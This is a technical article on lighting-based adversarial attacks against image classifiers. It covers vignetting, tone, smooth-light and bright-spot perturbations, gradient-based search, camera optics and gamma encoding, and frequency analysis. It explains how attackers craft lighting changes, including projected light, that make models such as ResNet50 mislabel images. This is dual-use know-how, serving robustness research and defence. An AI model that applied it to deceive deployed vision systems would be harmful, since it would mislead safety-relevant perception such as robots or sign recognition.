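# Lighting-based adversarial perturbations on image classifiers: vignetting, brightness changes and overexposed spots

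## What is a lighting-based adversarial perturbation?

A lighting-based adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that imitates a change in light, exposure or lens shading, and that an attacker selects so that an image classifier gives a wrong label. *AVA* (2021), a paper on the "adversarial vignetting attack", gives an example in which ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, labels a photograph "Bison". The attack gradually darkens the photograph towards its edges and corners, and ResNet50 then labels it "Hippo". Almost every lens produces some of this darkening, which photographers call vignetting, but the attack adjusts the strength and shape of the darkening and keeps the adjustments that push ResNet50 away from the right answer.

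Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, set three conditions for an adversarial example: the model labels the original correctly, it labels the altered image wrongly, and people label both correctly. The last condition is important for lighting because turning a photograph black can defeat a classifier. People cannot recognise a black photograph either, so we would learn nothing about the classifier from its failure.

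### How an attacker searches for a wrong label

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. For each of the K classes it knows, it computes a score, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities q that add up to one:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, J = −ln q_y, measures how badly these probabilities fit the true class y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker changes the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

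Suppose a hypothetical classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a bison. Its logits are 4.0 for bison, 3.0 for hippo and 1.0 for ox, which give probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 and a loss of 0.35. Darkening the corners of the photograph changes the logits to 3.2, 3.6 and 1.0. The probability of bison falls to 0.38 and that of hippo rises to 0.57, so the loss increases to 0.96 and the classifier mislabels the bison as a hippo.

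A higher loss makes an error more likely but does not guarantee one. While the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so no other class can rank above it. Once the loss exceeds ln K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has less than 1/K of the probability, so at least one other class must rank above it. The label between those two values depends on how the other classes divide the remaining probability. *ALA* (Sun, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on attacks through image lightness, uses a margin that follows the label more closely than the loss does. This margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, and a negative value always means a wrong label. In the invented example, it falls from 1.0 to −0.4. The attack in *ALA* lowers the margin, which is equivalent to raising a loss defined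 as the margin with its sign reversed.

The attacker can find a good direction by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how fast the loss changes as each input number changes. The best-known method that uses this gradient is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It adds noise in a single step, moving every pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever way raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later refinement that takes many smaller steps within the same limit and works better for the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that, in either case, the altered values must stay within the range an image file can hold, 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, so the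 attacker clips any values that fall outside it.

### The general form

Lighting attacks keep the loss and change what the attacker may adjust. Write f for the classifier, x for the original image and T for a lighting operation with parameters p. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{p \in P} \; J\big(f(T(x,p)),\, y\big)$$

where P is the set of permitted parameter values. In the basic version of *AVA*, T multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a mask that simulates a lens, and p consists of four numbers: the inverse of the focal length, a coefficient for the lens geometry and two for the tilt of the camera. Each has a bound. Two extra terms in the objective favour a long focal length and a small geometry coefficient, both of which keep the image close to the original.

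A noise attack fits the same template with T(x, η) = x + η, where η contains a separate number for each value in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore gives the attack 150,528 adjustable numbers instead of four.

The difference shows in the gradient. By the chain rule, the effect of one lighting parameter on the loss is a sum over all the pixel values it touches:

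$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial p}, \qquad x' = T(x,p)$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values 0.8 and 0.4, and the loss has gradients of +1.0 and −1.5 with respect to them. Noise of size 0.01 that raises the first pixel and lowers the second increases the loss by about 0.01 × (1.0 + 1.5) = 0.025. A brightness factor multiplies both pixels, so it must raise or lower them together. The gradient of the loss with respect to this factor is only 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.2, because the two contributions largely cancel. The attacker therefore needs a 12.5% increase in brightness for the same gain, which changes the pixels by 0.10 and 0.05, ten and five times as much as the noise did. Attackers who use lighting accept large changes in pixel values because the changes have a plausible physical cause.

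How much they have to accept depends on how flexible T is. A second version of the vignetting attack lets the mask vary independently from pixel to pixel outside a central region, which makes it more like noise. The number of values each attack adjusts is therefore the first thing to compare between two "lighting" attacks.

### Four families of lighting change

The attacks in this field use four main kinds of operation T. Vignetting darkens the image with distance from its centre. A tone change uses the same curve across the whole image to map each lightness value to a new one. Examples include changes to overall brightness and contrast, and the attack of Sun and colleagues, which bends a curve made of several straight pieces. Smoothly varying light multiplies the image by a field that changes gradually across it and need not centre on anything, like daylight from a window at one side. Local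 spots brighten a small area, often until the pixels there reach the maximum value and lose their detail.

The table shows one invented example of each, applied to an image whose centre and two upper-corner pixels all start at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Operation | Centre | Upper left | Upper right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignetting that removes 40% at the corners | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Tone change that dims everything by 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
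| Smooth light, 25% stronger at the left and 25% weaker at the right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Bright spot in the upper right corner | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The families overlap. Vignetting is a smoothly varying field with a fixed centre and a shape that comes from lens optics, and a wide, faint spot is hard to tell from a window. The multiplications above act directly on stored pixel values, which are not proportional to the light that reached the camera.

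### How researchers measure the change and its effect

A perturbation budget limits what the attacker may do. In noise attacks, it is usually a limit on a norm, a single number for the size of the pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the two-pixel example, the noise has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.014, while the brightness change has an L-infinity norm of 0.10 and an L2 norm of 0.11. Lighting attacks would exceed most such budgets, so their designers tend to limit physical parameters instead.

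They defend the looser limit on the grounds that someone who sees an altered photograph seldom has the original to compare it with, so a large change can go unnoticed if the result looks like an ordinary photograph. *Light as Deception* (2025) calls attacks that rely on this "non-suspicious" and counts changes of light, colour and meaning among them.

Because no norm bound limits how much the image changes, papers report automatic quality scores. Four are common, and lower is better for all of them. BRISQUE compares the local brightness statistics of an image with those of natural photographs, using a model fitted to human ratings of distorted pictures. NIQE uses similar statistics but measures their distance from those of a collection of undistorted photographs, without using human ratings. PIQE divides the image into blocks and estimates the distortion in those with visible detail. These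 three are called no-reference scores because they need only the altered image. LPIPS also needs the original. It passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal responses.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, so it depends on which images are counted. If a classifier labels 750 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack turns 300 of those 750 into errors, the success rate is 40%. Counting all 1,000 photographs raises the rate to 55%, because it adds the 250 that the classifier had already mislabeled before the attack and still mislabels.

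### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and uses them to adjust the altered images it submits. Fang and colleagues add a gray-box category for attackers with partial knowledge of the model. They also distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label. The vignetting and lightness attacks described so far are white-box and untargeted. However, they have only a handful of parameters to search, so a black-box version would be much easier than a black-box attack that must set 150,528 pixel values.

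An attacker with no access to the target model can craft images against their own model that may also fool the target. This is called transfer, and NIST (2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute, lists it separately from white-box and black-box evasion. It is usually weaker than a direct attack. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network without special protection misclassified 89.4% of noise examples built with its own gradients. It misclassified 40.9% of those built on a second network, which the researchers had trained to resist such noise. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model supplied the gradients and which model classified the images.

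### Chosen light and random light

Photographs also vary in brightness naturally, and researchers test classifiers on that variation too. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of 75 standard degradations (15 types at five levels of severity), and distinguished corruption tests from attacks in a way the field still uses. A corruption test measures average performance over changes chosen without regard to the classifier, while an attack measures performance under the worst change for that classifier within a set limit. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) makes the average finer by sampling parameter values uniformly at random from the full range of visible change.

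A corruption test and an adversarial attack can give very different results on the same model. For example, a classifier might be tested at eleven brightness settings, from 50% to 150% in steps of ten percentage points, and fail on each photograph at exactly one setting, which varies between photographs. Its accuracy on the corruption test would be 91%, but an attacker who can choose the setting for each photograph would succeed on all of them.

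*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) measures the gap between random and optimised lighting for robots that navigate indoors from camera images. These robots are not classifiers, but they depend on similar vision networks. Random light intensities made them fail in 12.20% to 75.00% of cases, depending on the agent and the task, and optimised intensities raised the range to between 47.27% and 100%. Since random light alone can cause such high failure rates, a lighting attack reported without a random baseline may owe much of its success to a model that handles unusual light badly in general.

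### Altered files and altered scenes

Most of the attacks named above have only been computed on stored images. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which change the scene or interfere with the camera before that. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) gave an early demonstration of a physical attack by projecting light onto a real scene in front of a classifier's camera. They argued that digital attacks apply only where an adversary can replace the classifier's input, for instance by intercepting images on their way to an online service.

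A physical lighting attack works only if the camera records the change in light. Sensors lose fine detail, so Fang and colleagues expect most physical attacks to need changes large enough for people to see. A camera that sets its own exposure may also compensate for an evenly dimmed scene and undo the attack. Patterns of projected light optimised for one classifier often fail on others, according to *CAPAA* (2025), which proposes optimising against several at once. Success in digital tests therefore shows that a classifier is sensitive to a pattern of brightness, but not that anyone could produce that pattern with a lamp.

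### History

Research on adversarial images began with noise. In the early 2010s, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make neural networks misclassify images, and that several networks often misclassified the same altered image. The fast gradient sign method followed in 2014. Its standard example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after faint noise is added. The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

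Between 2016 and 2018, researchers tested such images in the physical world, mainly by printing them, and found that photographs of the printouts still fooled classifiers. Natural-looking attacks became more common from about 2020, and their designers saw practical problems with noise. Sun and colleagues list three: filters can remove it, it transfers poorly to other models, and some of it vanishes when software rounds pixel values to whole numbers. Work on the exposure of medical photographs and on uneven brightness in X-ray images appeared in 2020, the vignetting attack in 2021 and the lightness attack in 2022. These groups disagreed about what looks natural. *AVA* uses vignetting because people accept it as part of a photograph, whereas Sun and colleagues consider it uncommon enough to arouse suspicion.

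Since 2025, research attention has moved to newer systems. *Light as Deception* relights images to mislead models trained on pairs of images and text. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) searches for the height, width, intensity and colour of a spotlight that makes a robot fail. It uses a lighting operator with adjustable parameters, equivalent to T(x, p) in the classifier attacks. The research on classifiers is still older and narrower. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) observes that most attacks with real light have focused on particular uses, such as traffic-sign recognition, and on convolutional networks, which include ResNet50.

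## How does a camera turn light into pixel values?

The lighting operations described so far multiply stored pixel values by a factor. A real change of light happens earlier, in front of the lens, and the camera then processes it in several steps. Goldman and Chen (2005), in *Vignette and Exposure Calibration and Compensation*, condense these steps into one equation for the value P of a pixel:

$$P = g\big(t \, L \, M(R)\big)$$

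L is the radiance of a point in the scene, roughly how bright it looks from the camera. M is the share of light that the lens delivers at distance R from the image centre, with M = 1 at the centre. The exposure time is t, and g is the response curve, which covers everything the camera does to the measured light. The radiance is multiplied by the exposure time t and the lens falloff M, and the response curve g is applied to the product.

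### Light in the scene

A small lamp of intensity I at distance d gives a surface the illumination E = I cos φ / d², where φ is the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. A matte surface reflects a fixed fraction of this light, its reflectance ρ, and looks equally bright from every direction. With several lamps, the illuminations add up:

$$L = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\,(E_1 + E_2 + \dots)$$

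White paper with a reflectance of 0.9 is five times as bright as a grey card with a reflectance of 0.18 lying next to it. Doubling the illumination doubles the radiance of both, so the ratio stays at five. An even change of light therefore preserves the brightness ratios between neighbouring surfaces, at least until the light reaches the camera.

### Why the corners receive less light

Goldman and Chen distinguish several causes of vignetting. In mechanical vignetting, something attached to the front of the lens, such as a thick filter or a hood that is too long, blocks light from reaching the corners. In optical vignetting, the lens itself blocks the light, because its opening looks narrower from the side than from straight ahead. Closing the aperture reduces this effect, since a small opening limits the light equally at the centre and at the edges. Natural vignetting comes from the geometry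 of light that arrives at an angle, not from blockage, and a smaller aperture does not remove it. Digital sensors add pixel vignetting, in which slanting light strikes the sides of the tiny wells that collect it.

The losses from vignetting can be large. Goldman and Chen photographed a white card at many positions in the frame and compared the light recorded at each. With a 100 mm lens at f/2.8, its widest aperture, the corners received 60% as much light as the centre, while at small apertures the same lens had almost no vignetting. The f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the opening, so a low number means a wide aperture. Goldman and Chen describe a 20% drop from centre to corner in one series of photographs as visually subtle, so viewers may miss a considerable loss.

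### The cosine-fourth law

Natural vignetting has a simple formula. Suppose a flat, evenly lit surface faces the camera at distance D, and a small patch of it, with area dA, sends light through a lens opening of area S. If the patch lies straight ahead, the light that passes through the opening is

$$\Phi_0 = \frac{L \, dA \, S}{D^2}$$

Now move the patch sideways along the surface until its direction makes an angle θ with the axis of the lens. Seen from the lens, the patch looks narrower, with an apparent area of dA cos θ. Seen from the patch, the lens opening also looks narrower, with an apparent area of S cos θ. The distance between them has grown to D / cos θ, and since light weakens with the square of distance, this contributes two more cosines:

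$$\Phi = \frac{L\,(dA\cos\theta)(S\cos\theta)}{(D/\cos\theta)^2} = \Phi_0\cos^4\theta$$

If the lens does not distort the picture, the image of the patch covers the same area of the sensor in both positions. The light per unit of sensor area therefore also falls by a factor of cos⁴ θ.

To apply the law to an image, we need it in terms of R. Let f now stand for the focal length instead of the classifier. Light at angle θ reaches the sensor at a distance R = f tan θ from the centre. R and f are the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is √(f² + R²), so cos θ = f / √(f² + R²), and

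$$A = \cos^4\theta = \frac{f^4}{(f^2+R^2)^2} = \frac{1}{\big(1+(R/f)^2\big)^2}$$

At R/f = 0.5, the angle is 26.6° and A = 1/1.25² = 0.64. The corners of a 36 by 24 mm sensor are 21.6 mm from the centre, so a lens with a focal length of about 43 mm gives A = 0.64 there.

Real lenses follow the cosine-fourth law only roughly. Gardner (1947), in *Validity of the Cosine-Fourth-Power Law of Illumination*, showed that it holds exactly when the lens has no distortion, the diaphragm sits in front of the lens and the object is very far away. If the diaphragm sits behind the lens, the corners receive slightly more light than the law predicts, by 7.6% at an angle of 40° and f/2 but only 0.4% at f/8. Most photographic lenses have the diaphragm in the middle, and their corners can be brighter or darker than predicted. Aggarwal, Hua and Ahuja (2001), in *On Cosine-fourth and Vignetting Effects in Real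 Lenses*, measured three lenses at six apertures each in front of a uniform light box, and none matched the law at any setting. They attribute part of the mismatch to pupil aberration, an uneven spread of light across the aperture.

### The Kang-Weiss model

The vignetting attack in *AVA* takes its lens simulation from Kang and Weiss (2000), in *Can We Calibrate a Camera Using an Image of a Flat, Textureless Lambertian Surface?* ("Lambertian" means ideally matte). Kang and Weiss wanted to recover a camera's focal length and other properties from a single photograph of blank paper, using only the way the paper darkens across the frame. Their model multiplies three factors:

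$$V = A \cdot G \cdot T$$

$$G = 1 - \alpha R, \qquad T = \cos\tau\left(1+\frac{\tan\tau}{f}\,(u\sin\chi - v\cos\chi)\right)^3$$

A is the cosine-fourth factor. G, the geometric factor, accounts for light blocked by parts of the lens, and approximates the loss as increasing linearly with distance from the centre. In the simulations, the coefficient α went up to 0.001 per pixel, at which G removes 12% of the light 120 pixels from the centre. Zheng, Lin and Kang (2006), in *Single-Image Vignetting Correction*, later replaced the straight line with a polynomial, which fitted their measurements better.

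The tilt factor T accounts for paper that does not face the camera squarely. The paper tilts by an angle τ around an axis whose direction is χ, and u and v are the pixel's horizontal and vertical positions relative to the centre. Kang and Weiss obtain the cube from one factor for the paper's foreshortening and two for its changed distance from the lens.

If the paper tilts by 10° along the line between two points on opposite sides of the image, both at R/f = 0.5, V differs between them. A is 0.64 at both points, and G is 0.90 if the lens blocks a tenth of the light there. T is 1.27 on the near side and 0.75 on the far side, so V is 0.73 on the near side and 0.43 on the far side. A and G vary only with distance from the centre, while T changes gradually from one side of the image to the other.

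The physical basis for the ramp is weak. Zheng and colleagues point out that tilt is a property of the scene, not the lens, and they leave its effect in place when they correct a photograph. The derivation also wrongly assumes that each pixel always covers the same area of paper. A pixel covers more of the paper where the sheet slants away or is farther from the camera, and for evenly lit matte paper this gain exactly offsets the losses in T. Goldman and Chen's equation accordingly has no tilt term. In practice, a tilted sheet shows a ramp mainly because one end is closer to the lamp.

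Kang and Weiss's experiments with real cameras are consistent with this doubt but do not settle it. In the two tests they report in detail, their estimated focal lengths were about 7% and 20% below those from a standard calibration method. Their tilt estimates were −0.3° and −0.2°, while the standard method gave −40.0° and −9.1°. They suspected that their method did not properly separate tilt from the position of the image centre, and noted that the standard method is also unstable when the sheet of paper almost faces the camera.

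In the tilt factor, *AVA* squares the term (u sin χ − v cos χ) instead of cubing the whole bracket. A square is never negative, so for a positive τ this version brightens both sides of the image relative to the centre. The square may be a misprint, but the two formulas produce different masks, so anyone who reproduces the attack has to choose between them.

### Exposure and saturation

The amount of light that the sensor collects is proportional to the exposure time and to the area of the lens opening. With f-number N, the exposure is

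$$H \propto \frac{t \, L \, M}{N^2}$$

Doubling the exposure time t doubles the exposure H, and so does opening the aperture from f/4 to f/2.8. A wider aperture also strengthens optical vignetting, so two photographs with the same overall exposure can differ in how dark their corners are.

Each point on the sensor is a photodiode, which converts light into electric charge and can hold only a limited amount of it. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a phone's small photodiodes hold less charge than those of a larger camera. A typical phone sensor records 1,024 levels of light per pixel, while a larger camera records between 4,096 and 16,384. The camera may also multiply the signal by a gain, the ISO setting, which brightens dark scenes but amplifies noise.

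Even in complete darkness, a sensor produces a small positive reading, the black level b. The camera subtracts it and divides by the usable range up to the white level w. Clipping then limits the normalised value s:

$$s = \min\left(1, \; \frac{\text{raw} - b}{w - b}\right)$$

With a black level of 64 and a white level of 1,023, a raw reading of 256 is scaled to 0.20. Raw values below the clipping point are linear in the light that reached the sensor (*Image color correction, enhancement, and editing*, 2021). Above that point, any amount of light gives a value of 1.

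Many cameras correct vignetting at this stage. The manufacturer measures how light falls off across the sensor, and the camera divides each pixel's value by the fraction of light expected at its position, with small adjustments for each frame. A phone photograph may therefore show much less vignetting than the lens produced, and M in Goldman and Chen's equation then represents only the vignetting that remains after correction.

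### Tone curve and storage

The camera next fills in the missing colours, because each photodiode measures only red, green or blue, and scales the three colour channels so that grey objects look grey under the light of the scene. It then applies a tone curve. In its simplest form, which *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) calls gamma compression, the curve raises each value to a power between 0 and 1. With the common "gamma 2.2", the encoded value v is

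$$v = s^{1/2.2}, \qquad s = v^{2.2}$$

A file with 8 bits per channel stores the encoded value v as a whole number, P = round(255 v), so a linear value of 0.20 is encoded as 0.48 and stored as 123. The curve gives dark tones, where people notice small differences most easily, a larger share of the 256 levels. The darkest 1% of the range of light spans about 31 levels with encoding and about 3 without it. Most cameras then apply lossy compression such as JPEG.

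Gamma 2.2 only approximates real tone curves, but it is close enough to show what happens when the light changes. sRGB, the usual standard for images on the web, has a short straight section near black before the curve begins. Cameras often compress the range of brightness further in a separate step called tone mapping, which *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) places before the gamma curve. According to Delbracio and colleagues, much of this processing is proprietary, and two manufacturers with the same chip can tune it differently. Most phones also merge several exposures into one picture.

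### Three worked examples

Natural vignetting in the lens reduces the light to 0.64 of its central level at points whose distance from the image centre is half the focal length (R/f = 0.5). Gamma encoding then makes the pixel value 0.64^(1/2.2), or about 0.82, of its central level, so a 36% loss of light lowers the pixel value by only about 18%.

A pixel with an encoded value of 0.5 has a linear value of 0.5^2.2 ≈ 0.218. Doubling the exposure raises the linear value to 0.435, which is encoded as 0.69. In 8-bit numbers, the pixel goes from 128 to 175, whereas doubling the stored value would have taken it to the maximum of 255.

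Doubling the exposure of a pixel with an encoded value of 0.8 would raise its linear value from 0.612 to 1.22. The sensor cannot record more than 1, so the pixel clips and its stored value goes from 204 to 255. Every other pixel with an encoded value above 0.73 also clips, because its linear value was already above one half. A patch of sky with encoded values between 0.75 and 0.95 becomes a uniform 1, and its clouds disappear.

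### Why scaling pixels is not the same as scaling light

Below the clipping point, multiplying the light by k multiplies the encoded value by k^(1/2.2). An attack that multiplies encoded values by k therefore simulates multiplying the light by k^2.2, a much larger change. *AVA* describes no step that converts the pixels to linear light before it applies V. Zheng and colleagues, who fit the same model to remove vignetting, recommend calibrating the camera's response beforehand so that the pixel values are linear.

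The table compares the two operations at the corner of a 36 by 24 mm sensor, using the cosine-fourth factor alone.

| Focal length | R/f | Share of light, A | Encoded value after a real loss of light | Share of light implied by multiplying encoded values by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 50 mm | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 43 mm | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 28 mm | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

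The encoded values in the fourth column are relative to the centre. If an attacker applies a mask with R/f set to 0.5 to an encoded photograph, the corners look as they would with a much wider lens, with R/f at about 0.80. A mask that lowers the encoded values in the corners by 40% corresponds to a loss of about two thirds of the light. Goldman and Chen found that high-quality fixed lenses lose 30% to 40% of the light at their widest aperture, which lowers encoded values by only 15% to 21%.

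The resulting picture is still physically possible. Goldman and Chen prove that, if the response curve is unknown, the strength of the vignetting cannot be determined from a photograph, because changing the power in the response curve can exactly offset a change in the power of the falloff. A mask applied to encoded pixels therefore matches some real falloff, but not the one produced by the focal length in the formula. This mismatch matters when researchers justify a perturbation budget by citing realistic lens parameters.

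With other curves, multiplying all the stored pixel values by a single factor can't reproduce the effect of scaling the light. On the straight section of the sRGB curve, doubling the light doubles the encoded value, so 0.02 becomes 0.04. At an encoded value of 0.5, doubling the light multiplies the value by only 1.37.

Reducing the exposure and scaling the stored pixel values also give different results in clipped areas. Suppose a lamp sends a pixel 1.8 times as much light as it can record, so the file stores 1.0. Halving the exposure would give a linear value of 0.9, which encodes to 0.95, and would bring back the detail around that pixel. Multiplying the stored values by 0.73, which is equivalent to halving the light in unclipped areas, turns the whole clipped area a flat grey of 0.73.

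A more faithful simulation decodes the pixel, changes the light, clips and encodes again:

$$v' = \Big(\min\big(1,\; k\,v^{2.2}\big)\Big)^{1/2.2}$$

It still cannot restore values that the first exposure clipped. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement*, use a similar method for sensor noise. They estimate the raw values behind a finished photograph, add noise to them and run the result through a simulated camera, because a camera's processing changes the character of the noise. Their "attack" produces difficult training images for software that brightens dark photographs, and does not target a classifier.

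### Bright sources, clipping and glare

Suppose two neighbouring surfaces have linear values of 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of four to one. If a lamp shining on that part of the scene makes the illumination there six times as strong, their values would be 1.20 and 0.30, but the brighter surface clips at 1, so the ratio falls to about 3.3 to one. At 24 times the original illumination, both surfaces clip and the boundary between them disappears from the image.

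Clipping can also change colours, because it affects each channel separately. An orange surface with linear values of 0.6 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.1 for blue would reach 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 under four times the light. Red and green clip at 1, so the surface appears yellow in the image.

Some light from a bright source does not travel along the path that forms the image. It reflects between the glass surfaces of the lens or scatters off dust and scratches, and then lands elsewhere on the sensor. This is glare. When it spreads over a wide area as a faint haze, photographers call it veiling glare, and to a first approximation it adds the same amount e to every pixel:

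$$s' = \min(1,\; s + e)$$

With e = 0.10, the surfaces at 0.20 and 0.05 rise to 0.30 and 0.15, and their ratio drops from four to two. Their encoded values rise from 0.48 and 0.26 to 0.58 and 0.42, so the difference between them shrinks by almost a third, even though nothing has clipped. A lamp shining on a perfectly black surface would leave it black because the surface reflects no light, but glare would brighten it. A multiplied mask therefore cannot reproduce glare, and an attack that searches over the position and size of a bright spot models only part of the effect if it adds the spot without the haze.

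### Automatic exposure

A camera set to automatic adjusts its exposure time, aperture or gain to the brightness of the scene. Suppose a simplified camera keeps the average linear value of the frame at 0.20. If a lamp with a linear value of 4.2, far above the clipping point, then fills 5% of the frame, the average rises to 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 4.2 = 0.40, even if none of the lamp's light reaches the rest of the scene. The camera halves the exposure to restore the average. The encoded value of a surface that was at 0.50 falls to 0.36, while the lamp, now at a linear value of 2.1, remains clipped. Real cameras weight parts of the frame differently, and some give less weight to very bright areas, so the size of the drop depends on the camera.

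Kang and Weiss encountered this adjustment by accident. When they photographed the white paper, the automatic iris on one of their two cameras dimmed the whole image and interfered with their measurements.

Illumination is never negative, so adding a lamp to a scene can brighten a surface or leave it unchanged, but darkening the surface requires removing or blocking existing light. An added lamp can still darken parts of the picture if the camera responds to it, mainly through automatic exposure. If a lamp makes the middle of a scene 1.56 times as bright and the camera shortens its exposure by the same factor, the middle looks as it did before, but the camera collects only 0.64 times as much light from the surroundings, much like vignetting. White balance can have a similar effect on a single colour. For example, a red lamp in one part of the scene may lead the camera to reduce red everywhere,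 including on surfaces the lamp does not reach. If an operator locks the exposure, gain, white balance and tone curve, the lamp can no longer darken anything in the picture.

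## How do lighting changes differ from high-frequency noise?

Besides being larger than attack noise and having fewer adjustable numbers, lighting changes usually vary more slowly across the image.

### Size

If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image change by the same amount c, the L2 norm of the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528\;c^2} \approx 388\,c$$

A uniform brightness shift of 0.1 therefore has an L2 norm of 38.8. Noise limited to 2/255, or two steps of an 8-bit file, has an L2 norm of at most 3.0. The shift is almost 13 times as large, yet a viewer would probably take it for a slightly longer exposure. Vignetting also has a large L2 norm, about 32 for a cosine-fourth mask that darkens the corners of a plain grey image with a value of 0.5 by 36%.

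A norm does not depend on how the changes are arranged. If the sign of the 0.1 shift is chosen at random for each pixel, both norms stay the same, but the photograph now has heavy grain. A budget that allows the harmless shift therefore also allows the grain. A budget of 2/255 excludes both, so a classifier that resists all noise within it may still fail under a brightness shift of 0.1.

Smooth changes can also be easier to see than noise of the same size. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that attack noise limited to 16/255 was normally hard to see but became visible when restricted to low frequencies. They concluded that the L-infinity norm is a questionable measure of distortion. A uniform shift in brightness looks harmless because it adds no pattern to the picture, but an equally smooth blotchy change does add one.

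### What the Fourier transform measures

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing and strength. Its spatial frequency is the number of times the pattern repeats across the image, so broad stripes have a low frequency and stripes one pixel wide have the highest. For a change δ to one colour channel of M by N pixels, the strength of the wave that repeats u times in one direction and v times in the other is

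$$F(u,v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{MN}}\sum_{m,n}\delta(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

The exponential is a compact way to write a wave. At u = v = 0 it equals 1 everywhere, so F(0,0) adds up all the changes. This zero-frequency term represents the average change in brightness. For a uniform shift, every other term is zero because the light and dark halves of each wave cancel.

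By Parseval's theorem, the squared strengths of all the waves add up to the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L2 norm therefore gives every frequency the same weight, although classifiers respond more to some frequencies than to others.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the main patterns. The table gives the share of the squared change at each frequency.

| Change to the four pixels | Zero frequency | One wave across the row | Alternating pixels |
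|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift: +0.10, +0.10, +0.10, +0.10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Darker ends: −0.12, −0.04, −0.04, −0.12 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| One bright pixel: +0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Pixel noise: +0.10, +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The single bright pixel spreads across the frequencies as the noise does, because sharp edges contain high frequencies. A soft-edged spot is concentrated closer to zero frequency. For the cosine-fourth mask applied to a plain grey image, about 75% of the squared change is at zero frequency, and almost all the rest is in waves that repeat once or twice across the image.

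A lighting attack on a photograph is only roughly a low-frequency attack. Multiplying a photograph by 1.2 adds a faint copy of the photograph to itself, including its edges, so the change contains every frequency that the photograph does. The change is still mostly low-frequency, because most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies. Clipping can add new edges around the flattened areas, and a steep tone curve can turn a gentle gradient into a visible step.

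### Early frequency studies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave at a time to test photographs, always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the classifier's error rate at each frequency. They plotted the results as a Fourier heat map. The centre of the map is the zero frequency, which is a uniform shift in each colour channel. They tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet50 on ImageNet (1,000 classes). With ordinary training, both networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A uniform shift is therefore among the least effective changes an attacker could pick at a fixed L2 norm.

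Yin and colleagues then examined what happens when a network learns to ignore high frequencies. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, averaged over five levels of severity. The last column is for a network that is given only images with the high frequencies removed by a low-pass filter.

| Change to the images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Training on attacked images | Low-pass filter |
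|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% |

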